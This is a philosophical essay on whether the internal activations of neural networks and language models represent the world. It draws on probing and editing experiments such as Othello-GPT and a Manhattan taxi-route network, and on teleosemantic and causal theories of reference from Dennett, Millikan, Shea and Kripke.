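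A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it. A tree's rings record dry summers, and a botanist can read them, but no part of the tree uses that record. A map that a probe finds may likewise be a map only for the experimenter. The probe may also calculate the property itself, from activations that contain little more than a list of the moves. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. Testing the probe on new games also helps answer Newman's objection, because a relation gerrymandered to fit the old games would probably fail on new ones.

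An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that the probe reads. The experimenter changes the activations partway through the network's processing and checks whether the output changes. In the courtroom, sliding the toy van forward would change the lawyers' conclusions about the crash, while scratching the table would not. In the board-game network, an experimenter might change the activations so that the probe reads a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. If the network then predicts the moves that a black disc would allow, its later layers were using those activations as a record of E6.

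### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran both tests on a network they called Othello-GPT. Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. Players flip a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own, and every move must flip at least one disc. The network's vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four, which are filled at the start. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves. Nobody gave it the rules, a picture of the board, or the information that B4 and C4 are neighbours.

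One version of the network learned from about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games that a program generated from random legal moves. After training on the random games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't simply memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top prediction was still illegal just 0.02 per cent of the time on games it had never seen.

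They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. The lowest error rates at any layer were as follows.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe read the board almost perfectly from the network trained on random games, but it did little better than the linear one on the untrained network. So the probe wasn't working out the board by itself.

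To edit the board, Li and colleagues reversed the procedure for training a probe. Training leaves the activations alone and adjusts the probe until it gives the right answer. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations until it reported the board they wanted, B′:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the set of activations and p(x) is the probe's output. L measures how far that output is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. They had to repeat the edit at several successive layers, because later layers otherwise used unedited activations and partly restored the original disc.

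They tried this on 2,000 positions, changing one square each time, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. They counted both missing legal moves and included illegal moves as errors. Half the positions could arise in a real game, and half could not be produced by any sequence of legal moves. For the first half, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the predictions from before the edit. For the second half, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

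No list of moves in the training data leads to those impossible positions, so the network can't have been looking up what usually follows a familiar position. Its later layers must respond to a separate record of each square, and these records can combine in new ways. Wittgenstein required a picture to have parts for the same reason, and in this respect the activations are more like the toy cars than his one-word code "Kilo".

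It is less clear what the activations picture. Nobody played the 20 million random games, so there were no discs and no board for the activations to be about. At most they represent a position abstractly, as a chess column can describe a game that never took place. The moves alone also could not show which corner of the board people call A1, because rotating the board by half a turn, which swaps A1 and H8, turns every legal game into another legal game. Human players settle which corner is which, and the experimenters used that convention when they labelled the probe's training data.

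### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded from the linear probe's failure that the network encodes the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and found that a linear probe could read the board if it was trained to detect whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which they described as "mine" and "yours". The network encodes discs this way, so a disc that stays black throughout the game is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for "black" fails because it has to give the same answer for both codes.

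This coding suits the network's task, since whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player moving, whatever their colour. It also shows how much a probe's results depend on the experimenter's choice of labels. "Black" and "white" are natural labels for someone looking at a board, but they made a simple code look complicated. "Mine" suggests a player who has a side, but the network predicts both players' moves, so "belongs to whoever moves next" is closer to what the evidence supports.

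Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models reached up to 99 per cent accuracy on a grounding test that used no labelled examples, and the board features they learned were very similar across models. This similarity makes it less likely that the first result was a quirk of one network, though all seven learned Othello from the same kind of data.

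### A street map of Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence of a map than it seems. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a game on a grid of seven columns, each 1,000 squares high. Players drop discs into any column with room until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, ignoring all earlier moves, will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full.

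They therefore proposed tests that look further ahead. Suppose two routes bring a taxi to the same corner, and the passenger wants to go to the same place in both cases. Any directions that work after one route should also work after the other, and the researchers call a network's ability to recognise this "compression". If the two routes lead to different corners, some directions should work from one but not from the other, and recognising these is "distinction".

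The researchers used New York taxi records to build a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, then trained networks on routes through it. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network trained on the shortest routes, another on shortest routes with slight variations, and a third on random wandering. All three proposed a legal next turn almost every time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations 91 per cent of the time.

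On compression, however, it scored only 0.10 out of 1. The network trained on random routes scored 0.50, although its score for distinction was nearly perfect. The researchers then took this better network's directions for 6,400 trips and tried to draw a map on which all of them were possible, adding false streets only when they had to. On the resulting map, some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others needed flyovers. Occasional slips couldn't fully explain this, because when the researchers introduced random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan.

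They also forced the taxi to make detours. At each step, with a certain probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. The table gives the percentage of trips that still followed real streets to the destination.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with variations | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
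| Random | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

Of the two Othello networks, the one trained on random games did well on the same tests, but the one trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board. A network seems to learn more about what is possible from random moves than from expert ones, perhaps because experts avoid so many possible moves.

### How a good map can give bad directions

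A map reconstructed from directions shows how the streets would have to run for the directions to be right. Even a driver with a perfect map will give directions that require impossible streets if she loses track of where she is. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found something similar in the network trained on random routes.

The researchers could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations at least 90 per cent of the time for nearly every intersection in Manhattan. In one intervention, the taxi was one turn from its destination. They replaced the activation pattern for its actual intersection with the pattern for another, also one turn from the destination but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 such cases, the network chose the turn that would have been right from the new intersection. It never chose that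 turn without the edit, and it did so only 8 per cent of the time when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection. They also found a "goal compass", a group of activations that encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

The patterns for the 4,516 intersections studied overlap because they share a space with far fewer dimensions. Late in a long trip, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the correct intersection weakens and the pattern for another can become stronger. Such trips were rare in training. When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern after every turn, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. In all 94 pairs of routes they examined that had failed the compression test, the activations had correctly identified the shared intersection,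 and the problem began later in the trip.

This overturns the earlier verdict only for the network trained on random routes. In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections, so that network still seems to have learned little of a map, even though it could find the shortest way across Manhattan.

These errors bear on whether activations can misrepresent. When the pattern for the wrong intersection takes over, the network may make a turn that would be legal there but isn't legal where the taxi is, so it is natural to call this a mistake about the taxi's location. Beckmann and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the illegal turns to such mistakes. In another 29 per cent, the signal is so weak that no particular wrong intersection explains the turn very well, which makes these errors closer to a malfunction, like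 the failing heart, than to a mistake.

The case for locating content in the activations is strongest here. The network's later layers use the activation pattern for an intersection to choose turns, so the pattern has a user that is neither a reader nor a language community. If everyone disappeared while the computer kept running, the pattern would still guide the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues use two conditions from the philosophers Nicholas Shea and Iwan Williams: the structure of the activations must match that of the thing represented, and the system must exploit the match. The second condition excludes arbitrary relations, which would make structural matches easy to find. It also excludes some impressive probe results. A probe can recover the latitude and longitude of intersections very accurately from this network, but Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the network uses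 these coordinates, so the only known users of that part of the map so far are human.

Even a pattern that the network uses could represent more than one thing. Intersections where the same turns are legal tend to have similar patterns. This limits the damage when the network confuses them, but it also makes it unclear whether a pattern represents a particular street corner or just "somewhere you can go north or east". Tests that follow the pattern from one intersection to the next suggest that it represents the particular corner. When the researchers inserted an intersection's pattern and supplied a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 77 per cent of the streets they tested. A record of the legal turns alone would not explain this, because two corners with the same legal turns can lead to quite different places.

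### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned why planets move as they do. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions without knowing about gravity. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and planet, m₁ and m₂, and on the distance r between them:

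F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

The researchers trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict where each planet would go next almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further on examples of the force acting on a planet and tested it on new cases. If its activations already encoded masses and distances in a usable form, a few examples should have been enough for it to get the new cases right. Instead, its answers in one group of solar systems fitted the formula F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The formula was different for each of the five groups they tried.

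This is evidence that the network didn't picture gravity, but it may still have pictured something else. Kepler's calculations were about Mars even though they contained no gravitational force. The network might likewise represent where planets are without representing what moves them.

In fact, it represented their positions poorly as well. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the problem to how the orbits were turned into tokens. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals had no more in common than any other two. After training, the network had only partly learned which intervals were close together, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise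 during training. A network given a long stretch of an orbit then learned to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, while one given only the most recent positions learned to encode forces.

The two networks learned from the same kind of orbits, yet one pictured a curve and the other a force, so accurate predictions don't settle what a network represents. The researchers also knew the answer beforehand, and limited the second network to recent positions because in Newtonian mechanics the next position depends only on those. Their result shows that such networks can encode a force, but it gives little reason to think that a network would do so just because it predicts well.

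Vafa and colleagues found a similar limit in Othello. When they trained a network further to report the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. This is compatible with the earlier editing experiments, because a record that later layers use to find legal moves need only include what affects them. The network may be unable to use that record for much else.

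### What a language model is poised to say

An early test on large language models gave equally mixed results. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. It solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted different further statements after each set, so it scored only 0.21 on compression. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but according to Beckmann and colleagues, Lepori and others reported in 2026 that language models can form representations from the text in front of them but sometimes fail to use them when needed.

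Unlike the squares of a board, the facts that a chatbot's activations might map cannot all be listed. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) therefore started from the words that a model might produce, and built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes per small change in each input. In *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, Bownds (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's average effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the activations are "poised to verbalize".

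A concept can be ready for use in words without appearing in the answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which country owns the island where Napoleon spent his first exile. The answer "Italy" doesn't mention Elba, but the lens might detect a state on the way to it that tends to make the model write "Elba". (The example is invented.)

The researchers call the set of such states the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate it in a band of intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues compare it to a "global workspace". In one theory of the brain, this is a small set of representations available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing goes on automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example that you can describe a plan to go shopping but not the adjustments that keep you upright.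 The theory is about conscious access, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* points out that the result doesn't show whether Claude, Anthropic's model, has subjective experiences. That question needn't be settled here, since a state could be about Elba without being conscious.

The lens avoids one weakness of an ordinary probe, because it selects activations by their effects on the output, but it labels them with words. It compares activations with what the model tends to write, whereas an Othello probe compares them with the state of a board, which anyone can work out from the moves and the rules. A state that makes "Elba" more likely might represent an island, or it might just be a step towards producing a word that English speakers use for an island. To tell which, we would need to know whether the state also tracks facts about Elba, and whether changing it changes the model's answers about ferries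 and beaches in the right way.

### A model of texts

Quentin Ruyant thinks that a language model represents words. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, he asks what determines what a language model represents, as philosophers of science ask about maps and scale models. He argues that resemblance doesn't settle this, because a bad map of a city is still a map of that city. He also denies that each user's intentions settle it. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to find her way around Brussels is misusing it, and her intentions don't make it a map of Brussels. Ruyant concludes that norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents. These norms may come from its makers, institutions or established practice.

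If a language model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", the output could stand for a kind of astronomical object or for an English word. Ruyant argues that it stands for the word. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and these pieces stand for parts of a word, not parts of anything undesired. Developers also train language models on texts rather than on direct data about the world, and call them models of language.

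Ruyant doesn't think a language model represents English as a whole. Its makers filter out insults and sexual content, favour texts that resemble Wikipedia, and then train the model to sound like a helpful assistant. So on his view it represents a class of appropriate texts that the makers have constructed, and someone who chats with it is using it to imagine how an appropriate conversation would go. The conversation is a fiction, even if every sentence in it is true, and it becomes a real piece of writing only when a person adopts it, for example by sending it as an email. He likewise regards AlphaGo as a model of Go games, not as a player. By the same reasoning, Othello-GPT would be a model of lists of moves.

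His arguments about tokens and training are not convincing as they stand. The word "kettle" refers to a kettle even though its letters don't stand for parts of one. A historian who knows Elba only from letters and books can still think about the island, and the taxi network encoded intersections even though its training data contained only labels and directions. The name "language model" is also weak evidence, since engineers chose it before anyone had looked inside one.

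Ruyant could accept all the experiments on activations, however. He discusses research that found the grammatical structure of sentences inside language models, and replies that people don't ordinarily use the models for this structure. His account concerns what the whole model represents for its users. A pattern of activations can represent something for the layers that use it even if the model as a whole is, for us, a tool for imagining texts. In the same way, the map on a delivery driver's phone represents the city, while a voltage inside the phone represents the charge left in the battery.

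It is harder to tell whether the activations themselves map the world or only texts. A theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode, on which Vafa and colleagues based their 2024 tests, shows why. In a system like the taxi routes, two situations count as different only if some list of directions is possible from one but not the other. A network with a perfect record of the taxi's position and destination would therefore also have a perfect record of which lists of directions could come next, and vice versa. Interventions don't distinguish the two records, because changing the taxi's recorded position also changes which lists of directions could come next.

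The taxi routes had a source outside the text. If Broadway ran somewhere else, the researchers' map would have been different, and so would the lists of directions and the network's parameters. This gives some reason to say that the activations are about Manhattan. But the training algorithm only checked whether the network had predicted the next direction correctly, and the network learned to do this well partly by keeping track of the streets. If a state's content depends on its function, we still have to decide whether the function of these activations was to keep track of the streets or only to get the next direction right.

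## A coin-detecting machine moved to Panama

The function of a part can change while the part itself stays the same. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, shows this with the coin slot of an American soft-drink machine. When someone puts in a quarter, the slot's testing device goes into a physical state Dennett labels Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Slugs, metal discs of about the right size and weight, can also put the device into Q, and it sometimes rejects a genuine quarter. We call these errors because the people who built and installed the device wanted it to detect quarters.

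Now suppose the device goes to Panama. American mints struck the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984, using the same stock as for US quarters, so an ordinary vending machine can't tell the two coins apart. If the device now has the job of detecting quarter-balboas, what counts as a success or an error changes.

| What makes the device accept | At work in the US | At work in Panama |
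|---|---|---|
| A US quarter | Correct | Error |
| A quarter-balboa | Error | Correct |
| A slug | Error | Error |

Nobody has altered the device, and all three objects put it into the same physical state as before. Dennett thinks whether that state now means something different depends on why the device is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, then the first one it accepts is already a correct detection, even if its counter still includes ten years of American coins. If it reached Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones do mean something once someone notices that the device is useful and starts using it.

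When Dennett proposed discussing this example, the philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that it was irrelevant because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived content. Dennett accepts that the device's content depends on its job, but he thinks the same is true of people.

### People as machines for their genes

Dennett asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You can hibernate in a capsule until 2401, but something has to protect it and keep it powered. You can't count on your descendants, so you build a robot to carry the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps form alliances with other people's robots. You will be asleep, so it must make its own plans, and some of them may go against your interests.

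Fodor and Searle hold that the robot's states have only derived content, however clever the robot is, because you built it to serve your purposes. Dennett replies that people are in the same position. The biologist Richard Dawkins describes organisms as survival machines for their genes, and natural selection designed us much as you designed the robot. So if the robot's content is derived, ours is too. The series of derivations ends with natural selection, which has no mind and represents nothing.

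Dennett also concludes that our content can be indefinite. Natural selection left no manual for our organs and brain states, so where two accounts of a function are equally well supported, he thinks no further fact makes one of them right. He imagines a tribe who use the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas they sometimes find in their marshes. All of it has been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call it "glug" too. According to Dennett, their past use doesn't settle whether "glug" meant methane or any gas of that family, so nothing settles whether they have made a mistake.

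Philosophers who think human content is original reject this. Saul Kripke was sympathetic to the idea that a person knows directly that she means addition by "plus". Searle holds that functions exist only relative to an observer's interests, so evolution can't give thoughts their content. Fodor tried to explain content without functions. A cow seen in bad light may make someone think "horse", but only because horses make her think it. Horses would still do so if cows never did, and Fodor took this asymmetry to show that her thought means horse. Dennett asks why the thought doesn't mean "horse or something that looks like one", in which case the cow would have caused no error.

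When Dennett compares us to the coin device, he uses "derived" for two different relations. The device depends on people who think about coins and want to detect them. Our thoughts may owe their content to natural selection, but it doesn't use or interpret them, so they aren't derived in the usual sense. Someone can therefore accept everything Dennett says about evolution and still call human content original. His point about indefiniteness is harder to avoid, because a member of the tribe can be completely certain that by "glug" she means glug, yet she can't work out from this whether acetylene counts as glug.

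### Three rules for getting from function to content

A frog snaps at a lead pellet that someone has tossed past it. The signal from its eye is wrong if it means "fly", but right if it means "dark moving spot", in which case the mistake comes later. Theories that explain content by function need a rule for choosing between these readings.

Dretske's rule starts from indicators, such as a doorbell, which normally rings only when someone presses the button. The doorbell, like the fuel gauge, can be wrong because it has a function, but electricians gave it that function. Dretske wanted to explain functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes, and he thought learning could supply them. On his rule, if learning gave a state control over behaviour because the state indicated something, the state represents that thing.

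Suppose a dog learns to run to the kitchen when it hears a tin open. The sound produces a brain state that came to control the dog's legs because it indicated an open tin. If someone later clicks a pen and the dog comes running, the state misrepresents. Fodor objected that calling this a misrepresentation requires a sharp end to the learning period. If someone had clicked a pen on the second day of learning, the state would have been acquiring the function of indicating tins or pens, and responding to later clicks wouldn't be an error.

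Under Dretske's rule, innate states also have no content. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, so the state that guides it would have no content. Dretske accepted this and denied that there are innate beliefs. Dennett answered that natural selection is also a process of trial and error, so if learning can give a state a function within one lifetime, evolution should be able to do so over many generations.

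Under Millikan's rule, a signal represents the condition that had to hold for its consumer to do its job on the occasions that explain why the mechanism survived. In the frog, the consumer is the machinery that snaps and swallows. Snapping at dark spots helped the frog's ancestors only when the spots were food, so the signal means roughly "food there now" and is false when the spot is the pellet.

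Millikan doesn't require the signal to be reliable. Dennett describes a case, suggested by Valentino Braitenberg, in which this matters. Many animals, from fish to humans, have visual machinery that responds to patterns with left-right symmetry. Natural scenes contain few such patterns apart from other animals facing the viewer, so the machinery roughly signals that something is looking at you. A fish turns towards the pattern and gets ready to flee. If the pattern doesn't matter to the fish, this is a false alarm. The signal can have its meaning despite many false alarms, provided it was right often enough to help. But it is hard to say whether the signal means "predator" or "predator, rival or mate", and Dennett thinks there is no exact answer.

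To decide what a state represents, Shea first identifies the system's task functions, which are outcomes that it produces reliably in varied circumstances and that selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. He then looks for a relation between internal states and the world that the system exploits, such as a correlation or a structural correspondence. A state represents the condition whose relation to it explains how the system achieves the outcome. The frog's signal correlates with spots on its retina and with food in the air, but the correlation with food best explains how snapping feeds the frog.

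Shea's rule favours the view that the taxi network's activations represented intersections, although this application of the rule isn't his own. The activations matched both the intersections and the lists of directions that could come next. Explaining the network's success by the match with possible directions comes close to repeating that it succeeded. The match with intersections explains more, because the streets determined which directions were possible.

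### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson denied that it recognises them, since it has never met them. He also denied that it means anything by "house", because it never learned the word.

Under all three rules, Swampman's states have no content at first. Under Dretske's, this is because none of them acquired its role through learning. Under Millikan's, they have no functions, and neither does his heart, because no ancestors' hearts explain why he has one. Shea's rule allows his states to acquire content quickly as he learns and survives.

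Many people find this hard to believe. If a bus comes towards Swampman and he steps back, we want to say that he saw it. The same events happen in his brain as would have happened in Davidson's, so it is puzzling how his lack of a history could change the explanation of why he stepped back.

Defenders of these theories can reply that content explains more than a movement's immediate causes. A frog snaps at small dark things because doing so fed its ancestors, and that history gives us a standard for calling a snap at a pellet a mistake. Swampman has no such history. But the reply works better for frogs than for people, because we don't look into a man's ancestry to explain why he avoided a bus. Swampman is still a problem for these theories, though a smaller one for Shea, who leaves him without content only briefly.

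### Selection in a language model

Harnad asked how a program's symbols could be about anything without an interpreter. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same about the vectors inside a language model, and answer with a theory of this functional kind. They argue that an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information. If such states help produce a model's words, the words also have meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

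Coelho Mollo and Millière first circulated their paper in April 2023 and published the final version in February 2026. Some copies still have the 2023 text, and the first replies were to that version. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, describes it as offering three possible sources of world-involving functions: human feedback, examples of a task given in a prompt, and narrow domains such as games. By June 2025, Coelho Mollo and Millière had regrouped these into two arguments, one about training after text prediction and one about text prediction alone. They had also added newer evidence for the second argument and a reply to Grindrod.

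They think language models meet the condition about information fairly easily. People write about things they have seen, measured or heard about, so text carries information about those things. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have told them. A language model gets all its information indirectly, whereas people get only some of theirs that way.

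The condition about selection is harder to meet. A model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and success at this depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can also give the model's internal states functions that concern the world. In their main example, the model learns from human judges who prefer the more accurate of two answers. States that carry information about the relevant facts help produce accurate answers, and training keeps them for that reason. The model can still make many mistakes, because a state can have the function of tracking a fact without always performing it.

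They make a more cautious argument about text prediction. Each situation can be described in a great many ways, so keeping track of the situation is often more efficient than memorising the descriptions. They cite the edits to Othello-GPT's record of the board as evidence that a network trained only on moves can do this. They think ordinary language models do it only in limited domains.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also apply their view to a version of Swampman. If someone set a new model's parameters at random and they happened to match those of a trained chatbot, the new model's states would have no content, because no training selected them. If a model trained only to predict text ended up with the same parameters, it would have whatever content prediction can supply, but none of what the chatbot gained from human feedback.

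In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post about the paper, Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from an automatic controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune the controller until it works, and people judge the success of both. There may be little difference under the paper's definition. Someone also chose the coin device for what it detects, and that history would remain if everyone vanished. So content that is independent of interpreters, in Coelho Mollo and Millière's sense, may be quite common among machines.

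### Predicting text, pleasing raters and passing a check

We can test the rule by asking what a state had to track for training to keep it. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss training on text and on people's preferences, but not training in which a program checks the answers. The example below and its conclusions aren't theirs.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many days February had in 1900. Every fourth year is a leap year, except for century years that aren't divisible by 400, so the answer is 28. The chatbot has an internal state that makes "29" more likely, and this state is active for 1896 and 1904 but also for 1900. If the state represents leap years, it misrepresents 1900, but if it represents years divisible by four, it is accurate and the mistake comes later, when the chatbot uses it to answer.

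When a model learns by predicting text, training keeps the state if it improves the predictions. Many texts mention 29 February 1904, but very few mention 29 February 1900. If the training data contain enough dates from early 1900, a state that tracks real leap years will predict them better than one that tracks division by four. If the data contain hardly any, the two do equally well, and the model's history doesn't determine whether the state tracks leap years or division by four, just as the tribe's history doesn't determine whether "glug" covers acetylene.

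**Pleasing raters** is a different standard. A rater who looks at a calendar will prefer "28", while one who remembers only that every fourth year is a leap year will prefer "29". Even judges who care only about truth, like those in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, have to go by what they believe. If their mistakes are scattered, truth explains most of their choices, and we can reasonably say that training selected the state for tracking leap years and sometimes rewarded an error. If nearly all of them share a misconception, training will favour a state that tracks the misconception. Calling the resulting answer an error then requires some other standard, such as the developers' wish for accuracy. But then people would have assigned the function, which is what Dretske wanted to avoid.

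In an **automatic check**, a program compares the chatbot's answer with the result of its own calculation. No rater's opinion about 1900 affects the reward, but the program can be wrong too. Microsoft Excel treats 29 February 1900 as a real date, a mistake kept for compatibility with an older program, Lotus 1-2-3. A check that relied on Excel would reward the answer "29" every time. In this respect a faulty program is worse than a group of careless raters, whose different mistakes may partly cancel out. Automatic checks do most to give the chatbot's states a function concerning the world when they can hardly pass a factually wrong answer or fail a correct one.

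Coelho Mollo and Millière come closest to this when they discuss robots. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, uses a language model to break an instruction into steps. The model doesn't change when the robot succeeds or fails, so on their view the robot's body adds nothing to the content of the model's states. RT-2, a later system, uses a model trained to turn images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. This training can select states for tracking a cup's position, for example, because picking up the cup depends on where it is.

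The same state in the chatbot can therefore be correct or mistaken about 1900, depending on what training selected it to do, much as accepting a quarter is correct for the coin device in one country and an error in the other. It is easier to find out what the coin device was selected to do, because the franchise holder can explain why he chose it, while a training algorithm has no reasons to report. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may track features that matter for prediction or reward without dividing up the world as people do. "Divides by four" is a mild example of such a feature, since people at least have a phrase for it.

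### Grindrod's objection

Grindrod doubts that language models are a source of the kind of content that minds have. He imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would probably learn to predict the text well and produce convincing new text. He concludes that learning to predict text doesn't give a model a function concerning the world.

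The example shows that good prediction isn't enough for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because text in the artificial language carries no information about anything its words refer to, so the model fails their first condition. Grindrod could reply that the training algorithm only compares one token with another, whether the text is in this language or in English. But natural selection depends only on how many offspring frogs leave, and the frog's signal still has the function of tracking food, because food helps to explain why some frogs leave more. The world might likewise help to explain why some states predict English well. This comparison isn't in Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, and the case for language models is weaker, because a model needs only to match what people wrote, whether or not they were right, while a frog has to catch an actual fly.

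Grindrod also objects to the argument from human feedback. He calls this training a "relatively marginal procedure" and, like Schüle, points out that earlier GPT models were already impressive without it. That kind of performance made people ask whether models' words mean anything, so he finds it odd that a small amount of further training should determine whether they do.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs and whether its states have content are separate questions. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex machine might produce impressive results without any. They seem right, since moving the coin device to Panama changed what its state represented without improving its performance. Their 2026 post adds that feedback and similar training have become more central to what models can do, which also makes "marginal" less accurate than it was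 in 2024.

Their reply leaves open how much of a model this training affects. Judges can compare answers only on some topics, and Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains in which the training emphasised accuracy. A chatbot might have states about the dates of wars that meet their conditions, and states about obscure villages that come entirely from text prediction. Grindrod, by contrast, thinks a chatbot's words can be meaningful even if its internal states represent nothing, because the words belong to a language that people already speak.

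## A chatbot's sentence about Peano

Suppose a chatbot prints "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence looks false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved, in 1931, that no consistent set of axioms of a certain kind yields every truth of arithmetic. The Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano (1858–1932) is best known for giving arithmetic a set of axioms. But the sentence is false about Peano only if "Peano" refers to him, and the chatbot has had no contact with him. If Grindrod is right, the word's reference must come from the language that people speak. We then need to know how a machine's tokens could belong to that language, and whether anyone has to mean anything by them.

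### How a name reaches people who know almost nothing

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) adapts one of Saul Kripke's counterexamples to a view many philosophers once held, that a name refers to whoever fits the information the speaker associates with it. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which wrongly credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. He texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke has made a mistake about Peano, but on the older view his word "Peano" would refer to Gödel, because his information fits Gödel, and his text would be true.

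Following Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen also suppose that both men's contemporaries called them "Georg Kreisel", and that later writers gave them the names we use. Luke would then be wrong even to think that Peano is whoever people in Peano's day called "Peano", but his text would still be about Peano.

Kripke's chain of uses starts when someone attaches a name to a person or thing by pointing or describing. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, quotes Kripke's example of a man who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman but can't remember from whom, and couldn't tell Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist. The man still refers to Feynman because he belongs to a community that has passed the name along.

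Kripke also requires that someone who learns a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, your use of it has a causal history that leads back to the emperor, but you are talking about an aardvark. A chatbot's words clearly have a causal history, so the dispute is mostly about this intention.

### A machine at the end of the chain

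Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke's text with a version of Putnam's ant, in which ants at a picnic happen to form the same sentence in the sand. Luke's word refers to Peano and the ants' pattern doesn't, because only Luke's word has a history of use that leads back to Peano. Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference, since he knows almost nothing about Peano.

People often argue that a chatbot's words don't refer to anything because the model receives only strings of symbols, and symbols alone don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in the training data have histories of use, which can settle what the words refer to even if the user has no access to them. Luke can't inspect the history of his word either, and he is wrong about whom that history leads to. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with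 only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to converse through the screen and wrote about Peano, most people would say that he had joined our speech community and was referring to Peano.

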